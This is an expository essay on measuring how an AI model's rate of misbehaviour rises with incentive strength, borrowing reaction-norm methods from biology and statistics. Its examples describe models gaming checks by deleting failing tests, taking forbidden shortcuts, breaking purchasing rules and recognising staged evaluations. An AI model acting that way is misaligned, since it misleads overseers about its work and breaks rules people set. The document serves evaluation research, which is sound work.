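# Incentive-Sensitivity as a Measurable Disposition of AI Models

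## What does it mean to describe an AI model by a response curve?

Incentive-sensitivity is the degree to which an AI model becomes more likely to misbehave as the incentive grows. Misbehaviour can mean breaking a rule, cutting a corner or deceiving the user. Researchers who test for it often report one figure, the percentage of trials in which the model misbehaved. A response curve shows that percentage at several strengths of incentive, starting from none. Biologists have drawn similar curves for living things since 1909 and call them reaction norms, and much of the vocabulary for the AI case comes from biology.

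Suppose an engineer asks two coding models to repair a program so that it passes its tests. With no deadline, Model A and Model B each cheat in 2% of runs, by deleting a test they cannot pass. The engineer then adds that the repair must ship within the hour and that the team will lose a contract if it does not. Model A now cheats in 4% of runs and Model B in 40%. (The models and the numbers are invented.)

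Describing Model B takes at least two numbers, one for calm runs and one for hurried runs, and more if there are deadlines of intermediate severity. Both models cheat in 2% of calm runs, so a buyer who saw only that figure would not learn that Model B cheats much more when hurried. Averaging the calm and hurried runs gives 3% for Model A and 21% for Model B, but Model B did not cheat at a rate of 21% in either situation. The average would also change if the engineer had run the hurried version twice as often.

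The engineer is measuring a propensity, which is what a model tends to do in a given situation, as distinct from what it is able to do. Both models are able to delete a test. A propensity depends on the situation, just as a boiling point depends on air pressure, so a reported rate is incomplete unless it includes the situation in which it was measured.

### Woltereck's water fleas

The idea of recording a trait together with its environment goes back to Richard Woltereck, a zoologist at Leipzig who studied *Daphnia*, the water flea. A female can reproduce without mating, so one animal can found a line with a single genotype, or hereditary make-up. The phenotype is the trait the animal actually shows. Peirson explains in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm* that Woltereck took his experimental design from Wilhelm Johannsen, who had bred pure lines of beans and barley, and wanted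 to use it to challenge the view that evolution moves by sudden jumps.

Woltereck (1909), in *Weitere experimentelle Untersuchungen über Artveränderung*, studied head height in water fleas, some of which grow a tall helmet. He kept his cultures at the same temperature, fed them a poor, medium or rich dose of algae, and plotted the average head height against the dose, joining the points into a line. The lines for three local races of one species had different shapes. On poor food, a practised observer could hardly tell the races apart. On a medium dose, the Moritzburg race grew a high helmet, the Borsdorf race stayed low, and the Kospuden race grew no helmet. On rich food, the Borsdorf race caught up with the Moritzburg race, while the Kospuden heads rose only a little. Anyone who compared the Moritzburg and Borsdorf races only on poor food or only on rich food would have concluded that they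 were the same.

Woltereck found parallel lines too. A long-beaked form of another species appeared suddenly in his cultures, and its beak was longer than the parent form's by about the same amount at every level of food. A single number, the size of that gap, can describe how such a form differs from its parent. Johannsen had treated hereditary differences in general as gaps that one could measure in any shared environment. But the difference between the Moritzburg and Borsdorf helmets varied with food. It was close to nothing on poor food, large on medium food, and close to nothing again on rich food.

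Woltereck concluded that an animal inherits the whole set of responses, which he named the *Reaktionsnorm*. A full account was not feasible even for one trait, since three food levels at three temperatures, in early, middle and late generations, already required 27 cultures. He was willing to accept a single curve at a middling temperature, but he considered a trait known only if it had averages for at least three food levels.

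One trait that Woltereck studied is close to a rate of misbehaviour. *Daphnia* can switch from cloning to sexual reproduction when food runs short, and he measured that tendency as a percentage. Three races all switched fully to sexual reproduction when starved and mostly kept cloning when overfed. On a medium diet, their tendencies to reproduce sexually were 50%, 75% and 100%. He also noted that each race needed a different amount of food to keep it at 50%, so he was already comparing races by their thresholds.

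He also argued that the lakes had gradually made these differences hereditary, but the curves do not depend on that claim. Peirson notes that Johannsen accepted the concept and equated it with his own concept of the genotype, and that biologists now commonly use "reaction norm" more narrowly, for one trait over whatever range of environments a study covers. This narrower meaning is the one that carries over to AI.

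### Lewontin's argument

The shape of these lines was central to an argument about statistics that the American geneticist Richard Lewontin made in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), which an epidemiology journal later reprinted (Lewontin, 2006). He wrote the article during a dispute over the inheritance of IQ, and Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, read it alongside his other papers of the time against biological determinism.

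His target was the analysis of variance, a technique for dividing up the differences in a population. It starts from one individual's score, *Y*, and the population average, *m*, and splits the gap between them:

*Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e*

Here *G* is the average score of everyone with the same genotype, and *E* is the average score of everyone in the same environment. The interaction, *GE*, is what remains for that combination of genotype and environment after accounting for their separate effects, and *e* is chance.

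Lewontin objected that *G* and *E* are averages over whatever was in the sample. For example, the lines for two genotypes might both rise with temperature but cross in the middle, so that neither genotype does better over the whole range. If most of the sample lives in the cold, one genotype will do better almost every time, and the analysis will show a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction. A different mix of temperatures would change that result, even though the genotypes themselves stayed the same. "Thus the appearance of the separation of causes is a pure illusion," Lewontin wrote. He compared the problem to measuring how much each of two men contributed to building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by volume.

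He allowed one exception, which is when the lines are parallel. The mix of environments then doesn't matter, and the analysis does recover how genotype and environment act. But he thought people assumed parallel lines far too readily. A small interaction term is poor evidence for parallel lines, because a sample from a narrow range of environments usually understates the interaction across the full range. Few people had drawn real reaction norms, and the examples he could find did not look parallel. Many of the lines cross in his replot of an experiment on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures.

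Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples don't clearly separate the effect of being in a place from the measurable factor there that produces it. A farmer may know that a crop does worse at one site without knowing whether the soil or the rain is responsible. The engineer with the two coding models has the same problem, because "deadline" is a label for a few sentences of text, and Model B may have reacted to the hour, the contract or the tone.

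### From genotype to weights

In the AI version, the model's trained weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, take the place of the genotype. The incentive replaces the food, and the rate of misbehaviour replaces the head height. The AI version keeps Woltereck's graph but leaves out heredity, which was the point of his work.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, make the comparison with the same animal. A water flea that detects chemical traces of a predator grows a helmet and a tail spine, while its clone in clean water does not. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, also gives different outputs for different prompts while its weights stay fixed. Ku and colleagues trained small transformers to test whether the biology could predict their behavior. Evolutionary theory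 predicts that flexible responses are an advantage where conditions change quickly and cues are reliable. The networks came to depend on the prompt under those conditions, and mostly on their weights when the task stayed the same. One prediction failed in one of the two tasks. When cues were perfectly reliable, the network kept using the prompt even though the task never changed, whereas in animals selection should act against unneeded flexibility because it takes upkeep. The analogy therefore has some predictive value, although Ku and colleagues tested it on learning, not misconduct.

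In one respect, models suit the method better than any organism does, because engineers can run the same weights thousands of times, changing one sentence of a prompt and keeping the rest. Unless someone has given Model B a memory, its earlier runs don't affect its later ones. Lewontin pointed out that nobody can draw a human reaction norm for a complex trait, because the same genotype can't be tested in a variety of environments. Woltereck had to use algae whose food value fluctuated for reasons he could not determine, and animals whose response shifted from generation to generation.

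The idea of a phenotype needs a small adjustment for Model B, because its deletion rate is a property of many runs. In a single run, the model either deletes the test or leaves it alone. The rate is therefore more like Woltereck's percentage of sexual reproduction than like head height, which can be measured on a single water flea.

The analogy is weaker for claims about models in general. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a study may cover ten or fewer. These models are also related, because new versions inherit code and data from old ones, developers train some models on the outputs of others, and nearly all of them have learned from much the same text. Ten related models therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones, just as ten siblings provide less evidence about human height than ten unrelated people. Developers also replace models so often that a curve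 may describe a model nobody uses by the time researchers publish it.

Language models also differ from water fleas in a way that more sampling can't fix. A model may recognize that its environment is staged, because the text that presents the incentive may also contain signs of a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether the model states it or they infer it. A very strong incentive often requires a contrived story, so a model may be more likely to recognize the test as the incentive gets stronger. A flat curve could then mean either that the incentive doesn't affect the model or that the model has recognized the test.

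### Baseline, slope, threshold and scatter

Ecologists who study animal personality already distinguish several features of such a graph. *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* (Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues, 2020) separates an animal's typical level of behaviour, how strongly it adjusts that behaviour to its surroundings, and how unpredictably it varies around its own pattern. In tracking data from 35 African elephants, individuals differed in all three.

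A plot of the two coding models shows the same features. The horizontal axis is the pressure level, an ordered scale from 0 to 5 of how strongly the situation favours cheating. The calm task is at 0 and the one-hour deadline is at 4. The vertical axis is the percentage of runs in which the model cheats. Both curves start at 2%. Model A's is almost flat and reaches only about 5% at level 5. Model B's rises at every level, to 5%, 10%, 22%, 40% and finally 61%.

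The baseline is the rate of misbehaviour at zero pressure, where the curve starts. Models A and B have the same baseline, but this may be partly a floor effect, because a difference in the underlying tendency is very hard to see when rates are this close to 0%. Ceiling effects hide differences near 100% in the same way, and Woltereck's races looked alike at both ends of the food scale.

Incentive-sensitivity proper is the slope of the curve, or how steeply it climbs. Because a percentage must stay between 0 and 100, curves flatten near those limits, so statisticians measure the climb in log-odds. This is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On that scale, Model B rises by about 0.87 per level and Model A by about 0.18. Hertel and colleagues describe the same pattern in perch, which swim more as the water warms.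 Some increase their swimming much more than others, so the differences between individual fish are larger in warm water.

The threshold is the pressure level at which the probability of misbehaviour reaches a stated value, by default 50%. Model B reaches 50% about halfway between levels 4 and 5. Model A does not reach it on this plot. Extending Model A's line would put its threshold near level 22, but the scale has no such level, so the number would be meaningless.

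Scatter is how far a model's behaviour varies around its own curve across scenarios and wordings at the same pressure level. At level 4, Model B might cheat in close to 40% of runs whether it is repairing code or filling in an expense claim. Another model with an identical curve might cheat in 5% of the coding runs and 75% of the expense claims. When scatter is large, the curve is a poor guide to how the model will behave in an untested scenario.

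Repeatability is a related quantity that describes a group rather than a single animal or model. It is the share of the total variation in a measured behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals. According to Hertel and colleagues, it averages about 40% across animal species and behaviours, but there is no reason to expect the same figure for AI models.

### One number per model

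The simpler alternative to a curve is a fixed effect, a single number for each model that the analyst adds whatever the incentive. Deadlines can still matter, but their effect must be the same for every model. The models' lines therefore differ only in height, with Johannsen's constant gap between them.

Adding a model effect to a task effect does not reproduce the cheating rates of Models A and B. The four rates average 12%. Model A's average is 9 percentage points below that and Model B's is 9 above, while the average for the calm task is 10 points below and for the deadline task 10 above. Adding these differences to the overall average predicts that on the calm task Model A cheats in −7% of runs, which is impossible, and Model B in 11%, when the actual rate for both is 2%. Under the deadline, the predictions are 13% for Model A and 31% for Model B, when the actual rates are 4% and 40%.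 Every prediction is off by 9 points. Those 9 points are the model-by-incentive interaction, which means that the effect of the deadline depends on the model. Working in log-odds removes the negative percentage, but the predictions still don't match the actual rates.

Lewontin's point about samples also applies here. In a test suite with nine calm tasks for every hurried one, Model A cheats 2.2% of the time and Model B 5.8%. With the proportions reversed, the rates are 3.8% and 36.2%. The gap between the models is nine times as large, even though the models are the same.

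When the curves are parallel, the fixed effect is the better description because it is shorter and loses no information. Whether they are parallel depends partly on the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is much smaller than a rise from 20% to 34% in percentage points, but the two are nearly identical in log-odds. Curves that cross are stronger evidence of an interaction, because they cross on both scales. Suppose Model C cheats in 6% of calm runs and 10% of hurried ones. It is worse than Model B on the calm task and better under the deadline, so no single number per model can rank the two correctly in both conditions.

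### The Four Shell Model

The genetic comparison has a short history in AI. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, March 2026) bases its Four Shell Model on it. An AI model's weights are the Core, analogous to DNA, and the hardware, instructions and surrounding context are the Shells around it. The data come from running EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash in Agora-12, a simulated economy in which AI agents trade, negotiate and try to survive.

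A Core Plasticity Index measures how far the distribution of a model's actions shifts from one condition to another. Mistral scores 0.057, the highest of the four models, and Haiku scores near zero. Mistral scores 950 on a separate index of sensitivity to an assigned persona. That index is defined as the difference between the best and worst survival rates, so a score of 950 does not fit the definition, because two percentages cannot differ by more than 100 points.

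Jeong also tested whether the effect of the language condition on survival depended on the model, and found that it did (F = 2.99, p = 0.039). F compares the variation explained by this dependence, called an interaction, with the variation left to chance. If there were no interaction, an F at least this large would occur about four times in a hundred.

That test is very weak evidence. Jeong gives no degrees of freedom, but the published values fit an analysis of about 60 runs in two languages, or seven or eight runs for each combination of model and language. The programme's totals of 720 agents and 24,923 decisions are larger, but agents in the same economy affect each other's outcomes, so they are not separate observations. The p-value is so near the usual cut-off of 0.05 that a few runs going the other way could have made the result non-significant. More importantly, survival is not misbehaviour,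 and languages have no order from weak to strong, so the test could not have produced a slope even with ten times the data. Jeong acknowledges the limits and classes the Agora-12 results as "case report-level reference material".

The follow-up a month later, *MTI* (Jeong, 2026), comes closer to a response curve. It turns the plasticity index into an axis called Reactivity and adds a check that a model can do something before measuring whether it tends to. For another axis, Compliance, the tester disputes an opinion the model has stated. The pressure escalates over five turns: polite disagreement, confident contradiction, an appeal to authority, emotional pressure, and a challenge to the model's competence. Jeong counts the turns until the model gives way, which gives a rough threshold. Across the ten small models in the study, the rate of giving way ranged from 0% to 100%. But the order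 of the turns never varies, so a model that yields at the third may have yielded to authority or to being contradicted a third time. Reactivity has a different drawback for studying incentives, because it records the size of a change but not its direction. A model that became more honest under pressure could score as high as one that became less honest.

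## How can the strength of an incentive be put on a scale?

If a perch swims more in warm water, the slope can be measured in extra swimming per degree, so a biologist at another lake can use the same unit and compare the two populations. Model B's slope was 0.87 in log-odds per pressure level, but a level was just a position on one engineer's list of six prompts. If the engineer had numbered the prompts 0, 10, 20 and so on, the slope would have been 0.087. If a second engineer wrote a different list, nobody could tell whether its steps were bigger or smaller than the first engineer's.

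Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, also contrasts properties of AI systems with length and temperature. Lengths follow well-established rules. For example, two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. For many properties of AI systems, researchers lack a firm basis even for ranking cases. Perrier recommends the representational theory of measurement, in which numbers measure something only if the relations between the numbers match the relations between the things measured. The numbers on a pressure scale therefore give an order only if level 4, for example, is stronger than level 3. Calculating a slope across the levels also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is equal to the step from 1 to 2.

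### What counts as an incentive

Researchers use the word "pressure" for at least seven things. In the coding task, the engineer could offer a reward for deleting the test, penalize failure, make it less likely that anyone will notice the deletion, set a deadline, let the model fail several times, threaten to replace the model, or tell it to succeed at any cost.

An incentive in the strict sense is a change in what the model's stated goal gains or loses by the act. If the goal is to get the repair accepted, the strength of the incentive to cheat is:

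*incentive = (p<sub>cheat</sub> − p<sub>honest</sub>) × S + R − q × F*

Here *p<sub>cheat</sub>* and *p<sub>honest</sub>* are the chances of reaching the goal by cheating and by honest work. *S* is how much depends on success, including any penalty for failing. *R* is any extra benefit from cheating itself, *q* is the chance of being caught, and *F* is how much getting caught would set back the goal.

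A payoff for the act raises *R*, and weaker monitoring lowers *q*, so both are incentives as long as getting caught would leave the model worse off. A penalty for failing raises *S*, but this matters only if cheating is more likely to succeed than honest work. If the model can fix the bug honestly every time, even a huge penalty adds no reason to cheat. A deadline lowers *p<sub>honest</sub>* if an honest repair takes longer than the time left. Repeated failure doesn't change the task, but it gives the model evidence that *p<sub>honest</sub>* is low. A threat to replace the model is an incentive only if the goal depends on that model staying in place and cheating would help keep it there. An instruction to succeed by any means changes the goal or seems to grant permission, but doesn't change any of the terms, so a model that then cheats may just be following the instruction.

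Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied several of these separately. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget, each with an official route and a shortcut. Telling the models that success was critical changed the rate of forbidden shortcuts by 0.0 percentage points. Blocking the official route raised it by 15.7 points, from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. The formula fits both results. While the official route was open, the models completed the task that way in about 96% of runs, so a shortcut could add very little to their chance of success, and higher stakes multiplied only that small gain. The result with the route blocked also depended on whether a model could work around the block, so the size of that effect is specific to these tasks.

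Permitting the shortcut also raised its use, by 6.2 points, and then making the permitted shortcut useless lowered it by 7.6. A scale that mixed permission with usefulness could therefore show a rise that had little to do with incentives. *Under Pressure* (2026) offers similar evidence from small language models. Wording that made visible success the only goal led to more shortcuts than wording that conveyed urgency. The study calls the first wording "pressure", although strictly it is an instruction.

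### Dollars and days

Money seems to be the safest scale, because $4,800 is exactly twice $2,400. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

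The prompt mentioned either no fine or one of three: a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit, or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit. A buyer who cared only about money would break the rule whenever the expected fine was less than the $2,400 saved, which means whenever the chance of paying it was below 100% for the $2,400 fine, 50% for the $4,800 fine and 33% for the $7,200 fine. The incentive to break the rule should therefore be strongest with no fine and weakest with the largest.

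Gemini 3 Flash did not follow that order. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, the model complied in 100% of runs with no fine, 34% with the smallest fine and 100% with the largest. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 90% or above throughout. Each rate comes from at most 25 runs and is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, but Gemini's drop is far larger than that. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickup made more parents come late, apparently because they treated it as a price. A straight line fitted to Gemini's results would miss the dip.

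The dollar amounts also make this axis look more exact than it is. The fine and the likelihood of an audit rise together, and the prompts give the likelihood in words rather than probabilities, so nobody knows how likely "unlikely" was to Gemini. The first level differs in kind from the others because its prompt doesn't mention penalties. A prompt that stated a fine of $0 would be a better zero point.

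Physical units have a similar problem, because equal steps in a unit can change the incentive by different amounts. The certified suppliers in this experiment delivered in seven or eight days and the others in two or three. Shortening a deadline from seven days to six would therefore rule out every certified supplier, while shortening it from ten to nine would change nothing. When an employee stressed a deadline in the condition with the smallest fine and a neutrally worded rule, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. That is a very strong effect, but it does not show how much compliance changes with each day.

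### Ordered descriptions

Many pressures have no natural unit, so researchers write a series of descriptions and number them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025), for instance, uses deadlines ranging from more than six months to under 60 minutes. Most readers would agree on the order of such a list, but its steps are probably unequal, since cutting a deadline from six months to three is unlikely to add the same pressure as cutting it from two hours to one.

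*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows how uneven numbered steps can be. Its experiment prompted GPT-4o to show a propensity at seven levels, numbered from −3 to +3, and estimated the level it actually showed. For one propensity the estimates were about −2.8, −2.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 2.5 and 2.9. The three middle prompts produced nearly the same behaviour, while the step from −2 to −1 changed the estimate almost five times as much as the step from −3 to −2. These prompts were instructions, not incentives, and the estimates fitted the middle levels less well than the outer ones, but there is no reason to expect numbered incentives to be more even.

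Experiments on stated pain have used both numbers and words to describe its intensity. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models played a game whose stated goal was to score points, but the best-scoring move sometimes carried a "pain" penalty. As the stated intensity rose, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models switched away from maximising points at some threshold in at least one version of the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at any intensity. A follow-up, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), expressed the same penalty either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight phrases from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". No rule converts between the two scales, so a slope per number can't be compared with a slope per phrase.

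The game also shows a limit of the strict definition. Pain was not part of the stated goal, so under that definition it gave no reason to give up points, yet it changed what several models did. A researcher could include pain in the definition, but only by assuming something about what the model wants.

### Letting the models set the scale

Plant breeders faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. A good site for barley has some mixture of rain, soil and temperature, and no single instrument measures the mixture. Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, used the barley itself. They grew 277 varieties for several seasons at three sites in South Australia, and scored each combination of site and season by the mean yield of all the varieties there. Then they fitted a line for each variety, with its own yield on the vertical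 axis and that mean on the horizontal one:

*yield of variety i in environment j = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> × (mean yield in environment j) + error*

They worked with logarithms of yield, which made the lines straighter. The slope *b* measures how strongly a variety responds to better conditions. The slopes must average 1, because the horizontal axis is the average yield of all the varieties. A variety with a slope of 0.8, which was typical of the highest yielders in the trials, responds somewhat less than average.

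The same method would work for AI models. The table gives invented cheating rates for Models A, B and C in four situations, with three possible scores for each situation. (A real analysis would use log-odds, but percentages make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean of A, B and C | Mean of A and B | Mean of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm task | 2% | 2% | 6% | 3.3 | 2 | 4 |
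| Repeated failure | 6% | 22% | 8% | 12 | 14 | 7 |
| Threat of replacement | 3% | 10% | 35% | 16 | 6.5 | 19 |
| One-hour deadline | 4% | 40% | 10% | 18 | 22 | 7 |

With all three models in the index, the threat scores 16 and repeated failure scores 12, so the threat counts as the stronger pressure. Without Model C, the order reverses, with the threat at 6.5 and repeated failure at 14. This changes the order of Model B's cheating rates but not the rates themselves. On the scale from Models A and B, they rise steadily from 2% to 10%, 22% and 40%. On the scale from all three models, they rise from 2% to 22%, fall to 10% and then rise to 40%.

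The circularity arises because Model B helps set the scale on which it is then measured. Its 40% under the deadline is the main reason the deadline scores so high. Model B's slope is 1.88 on the scale from all three models, but −0.40 if the analyst scores each situation by Models A and C alone, because the deadline then scores only 7 and the threat 19. In the barley trials, one variety was 1 of 277 and hardly affected the mean, whereas in a study of ten models each one contributes a tenth of the index.

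Leaving the tested model out removes that circularity, but the slope still depends on which other models are in the comparison. If every other model behaved exactly like Model B, Model B's slope would be 1, however readily they all gave in to pressure. The index also measures how much cheating a situation provokes rather than how strong the incentive is, so a badly worded prompt that confused every model into deleting the test would get a very high score.

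Breeders have found ways to reduce these problems. In *Heteroscedastic Reaction Norm Models Improve the Assessment of Genotype by Environment Interaction*, Carvalho Filho, Silva and colleagues (2022) graded the conditions in which Nellore cattle were raised, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. For two reproductive traits, they based the grades on a different trait, the animals' weight as yearlings. An AI study could grade situations by one kind of misbehaviour and plot another kind against those grades, or it could take the grades from models outside the study. A review, *Extending Finlay–Wilkinson regression with environmental covariates*, describes growing interest in replacing the mean yield with measured features of the environment. For AI, that would mean going back to measures such as dollars and deadlines, which have their own difficulties.

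### What stretching the axis changes

Suppose an engineer offers Models D and E bonuses of $0, $100 and $1,000 for passing the tests. Model D cheats in 2%, 12% and 27% of runs, respectively, and Model E in 2%, 5% and 27%. In log-odds, these rates are about −4, −2 and −1 for Model D and −4, −3 and −1 for Model E.

The same six cheating rates can make either model look more sensitive, or neither, depending on how the engineer scales the bonuses. If the engineer numbers the bonuses 0, 1 and 2, a straight line fitted to either model's rates has a slope of 1.5, so the models look equally sensitive and there seems to be no model-by-incentive interaction. If the engineer uses dollars, the slopes are about 0.23 per $100 for Model D and 0.27 for Model E, so Model E looks more sensitive. A scale that put the middle bonus close to the largest one would make Model D look more sensitive.

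Changing the scale of the horizontal axis does not change the gap between the two models at any given bonus. Model D cheats more than Model E at $100, and they cheat equally often at $0 and $1,000. If the gap in log-odds were constant, straight lines fitted to the same bonuses would have equal slopes on every scale. The problem arises from summarising curves with straight lines, and it gets worse when studies use different bonus levels. A study that tested Model D only up to $100 and Model E only from $100 upwards could not fairly compare their slopes.

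Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the levels in order. Renumbering the levels in this way doesn't change how the models rank at a given level. The curves of Models B and C also still cross, though the number at which they cross can change. Similarly, a threshold between the $100 and $1,000 bonuses stays between them, but whether it falls at level 1.6 depends on the numbering.

Choices often depend on changes in rank. Carvalho Filho and colleagues found that the ten best bulls for some traits differed between poor and good conditions. A farmer can use that finding even if the scale of conditions is rough. Similarly, someone choosing an AI model for rushed work can use how the models rank under a deadline without knowing how many units of pressure the deadline adds.

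### Checking a scale before using it

A flat curve is weak evidence that a model is insensitive to an incentive if the model never understood the incentive. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study of 23 models, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that whether a forbidden act would achieve its purpose had little effect on the models' behavior. But they did not know whether the models had understood when the act would work. Some of the cues were subtle, such as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later anyway, which made withholding an email between them pointless. One check is to ask the model, in a separate run with the same prompt, what would happen if it took each option. Asking in the main run could draw attention to the incentive or make the model suspect a test.

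The levels also have to be in the right order for every model. If the researcher judged the order only by the rate of misbehaviour, a reaction to fines like Gemini's would look like an error in the scale, when it may be real. It is better to ask each model, again in separate runs, which of two levels gives more reason to break the rule. If Gemini ranked the fines in the same order as the researcher and still broke the rule mostly at the smallest one, the dip would be a real part of its response curve. If it ranked them differently, the scale would be wrong for Gemini.

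Only one thing should change from one level to the next. *Resist and Update* (2026) compared pressure with matched changes in style and prestige. Pressure that should not have affected an answer made a small Qwen model change its answer 77% of the time, while the matched changes never did, which makes it much less likely that the model was reacting to just any change in the prompt. The wording's position in the conversation should also stay the same across levels. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured the discount rates of seven models, meaning how strongly they preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The same pressure wording produced a rate 4.5 times as high when it came as a follow-up as when it opened a fresh conversation. A test that presents its levels in a fixed order of turns, as Jeong's Compliance test does, therefore can't separate the effect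 of a level's strength from the effect of its position.

To study many influences at once, Järviniemi and colleagues set 12 features of each scenario independently and at random, so that no feature regularly appeared with another. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. They warn that such revision can bias a comparison between levels of an incentive. If a researcher revises only the most threatening version until a model misbehaves, and then deletes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher chose that wording for its high rate. To avoid this, they tested their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

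## How are slope, threshold and variance estimated?

Once a pressure scale is in order, an engineer can run each model many times at every level and note whether it cheated. The usual way to turn thousands of such yes-or-no records into a few numbers per model is mixed-effects logistic regression. It is logistic because it works in log-odds, and it has mixed effects because some of its terms describe the whole study while others describe a single model or scenario:

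*log-odds of misbehaviour = (a + a<sub>m</sub>) + (b + b<sub>m</sub>)x + u<sub>k</sub>*

Here *x* is the pressure level, *m* is the AI model and *k* is the scenario, such as repairing code or filling in an expense claim. The average model has intercept *a* (its baseline in log-odds) and slope *b*. Model *m* differs from the average by *a<sub>m</sub>* in intercept and *b<sub>m</sub>* in slope. The scenario effect, *u<sub>k</sub>*, moves the whole curve up or down, because some scenarios tempt models more than others.

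The analyst also assumes that *a<sub>m</sub>*, *b<sub>m</sub>* and *u<sub>k</sub>* each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) gives this as the textbook form for clustered data. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) fits nearly the same equation to a panel of language models, with correct answers in place of cheating and an assigned length, short or long, in place of pressure. It fits a separate slope for each model, which keeps the panel's average from hiding differences between models.

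The model-by-incentive interaction is the spread of the *b<sub>m</sub>*, which is zero when the curves are parallel. Some analyses omit this interaction. For example, in the regression by Järviniemi and colleagues, each model has its own intercept, but each incentive has the same effect on every model.

### A worked example

Suppose the engineer tests two newer coding models on a finer scale, from 0 to 10. They take over the names Model A and Model B, and the earlier figures no longer apply. The fitted curves (again invented) are:

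*Model A: log-odds = −3.89 + 0.50x*

*Model B: log-odds = −2.44 + 0.15x*

Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−L</sup>), which gives these cheating rates:

| Pressure level | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% |
| Model B | 8% | 11% | 14% | 18% | 22% | 28% |

If these were the only models in the study, *a* would be −3.165 and *b* would be 0.325, halfway between the values for the two curves. Model A would have an *a<sub>m</sub>* of −0.725 and a *b<sub>m</sub>* of +0.175, and Model B would have the same values with the signs reversed.

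Model A has the lower baseline, but each additional level multiplies its odds of cheating by about 1.65, compared with 1.16 for Model B. The curves cross at *x* = 1.45/0.35, or about 4.1, where both models cheat in about 14% of runs.

The threshold follows from the same equations. At a probability of 50% the odds are even, and the logarithm of even odds is zero. The threshold is therefore the level at which the log-odds are zero:

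*0 = intercept + slope × x, so x = −intercept / slope*

The ratio of intercept to slope is 3.89/0.50, or 7.8, for Model A and 2.44/0.15, or 16.3, for Model B, which is beyond the end of the scale. *Smiling muscle stimulation alters neural processing during emotional face comparison* uses the same ratio to find the point at which people choose either of two faces equally often. It calculates the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, with the delta method, which derives the ratio's uncertainty from the uncertainty in the intercept and slope.

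The estimate of Model B's threshold is much less precise than Model A's. If the engineer ran one scenario 100 times at each of the 11 levels, the delta method would give a standard error of about 0.18 levels for Model A and 1.9 for Model B. Even the 1.9 assumes that Model B's line stays straight beyond level 10, where there are no data. The same problem arose in *Confirmation of interpersonal expectations is intrinsically rewarding*. Some participants rarely chose one of the two options, so their fitted 50% points fell outside the possible range, and the analysis excluded the extreme cases. Excluding such cases from an AI study would remove the models that seldom misbehave, so it is better to report Model B's threshold as "above 10".

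A threshold can also be set at a lower probability, which may change the order of the models. The threshold equals the log-odds of the chosen probability minus the intercept, all divided by the slope. For 10%, the log-odds are −2.20, so the threshold is level 1.6 for Model B and level 3.4 for Model A. Model B has the lower threshold here, although Model A has the lower one at 50%. The 10% threshold is more useful in this case because few buyers would accept cheating in half of all runs, and because both models' values lie within the tested range.

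### Curves that level off

A logistic curve always approaches 0% at one end and 100% at the other, but a real model may not. It might leave the tests alone in 30% of runs however strong the pressure. Researchers who study perception have the same problem with people who sometimes miss even an obvious signal, and they add two parameters:

*p(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)*

*F* is the logistic curve or a similar one, *γ* is the floor and *λ* is the distance between the ceiling and 100%. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, researchers introduced *λ* because estimates of threshold and slope can be badly wrong without it when trained observers fail to reach 100%. Without *λ*, a steep curve makes a miss at the easiest level nearly impossible, so a few such misses flatten the whole fitted curve.

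The floor and ceiling also affect how the threshold is defined. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* places it midway between the two. For an AI model with a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 42%, the threshold is the incentive level at which it cheats in 22% of runs. This model has no 50% threshold because its cheating rate never rises above 42%.

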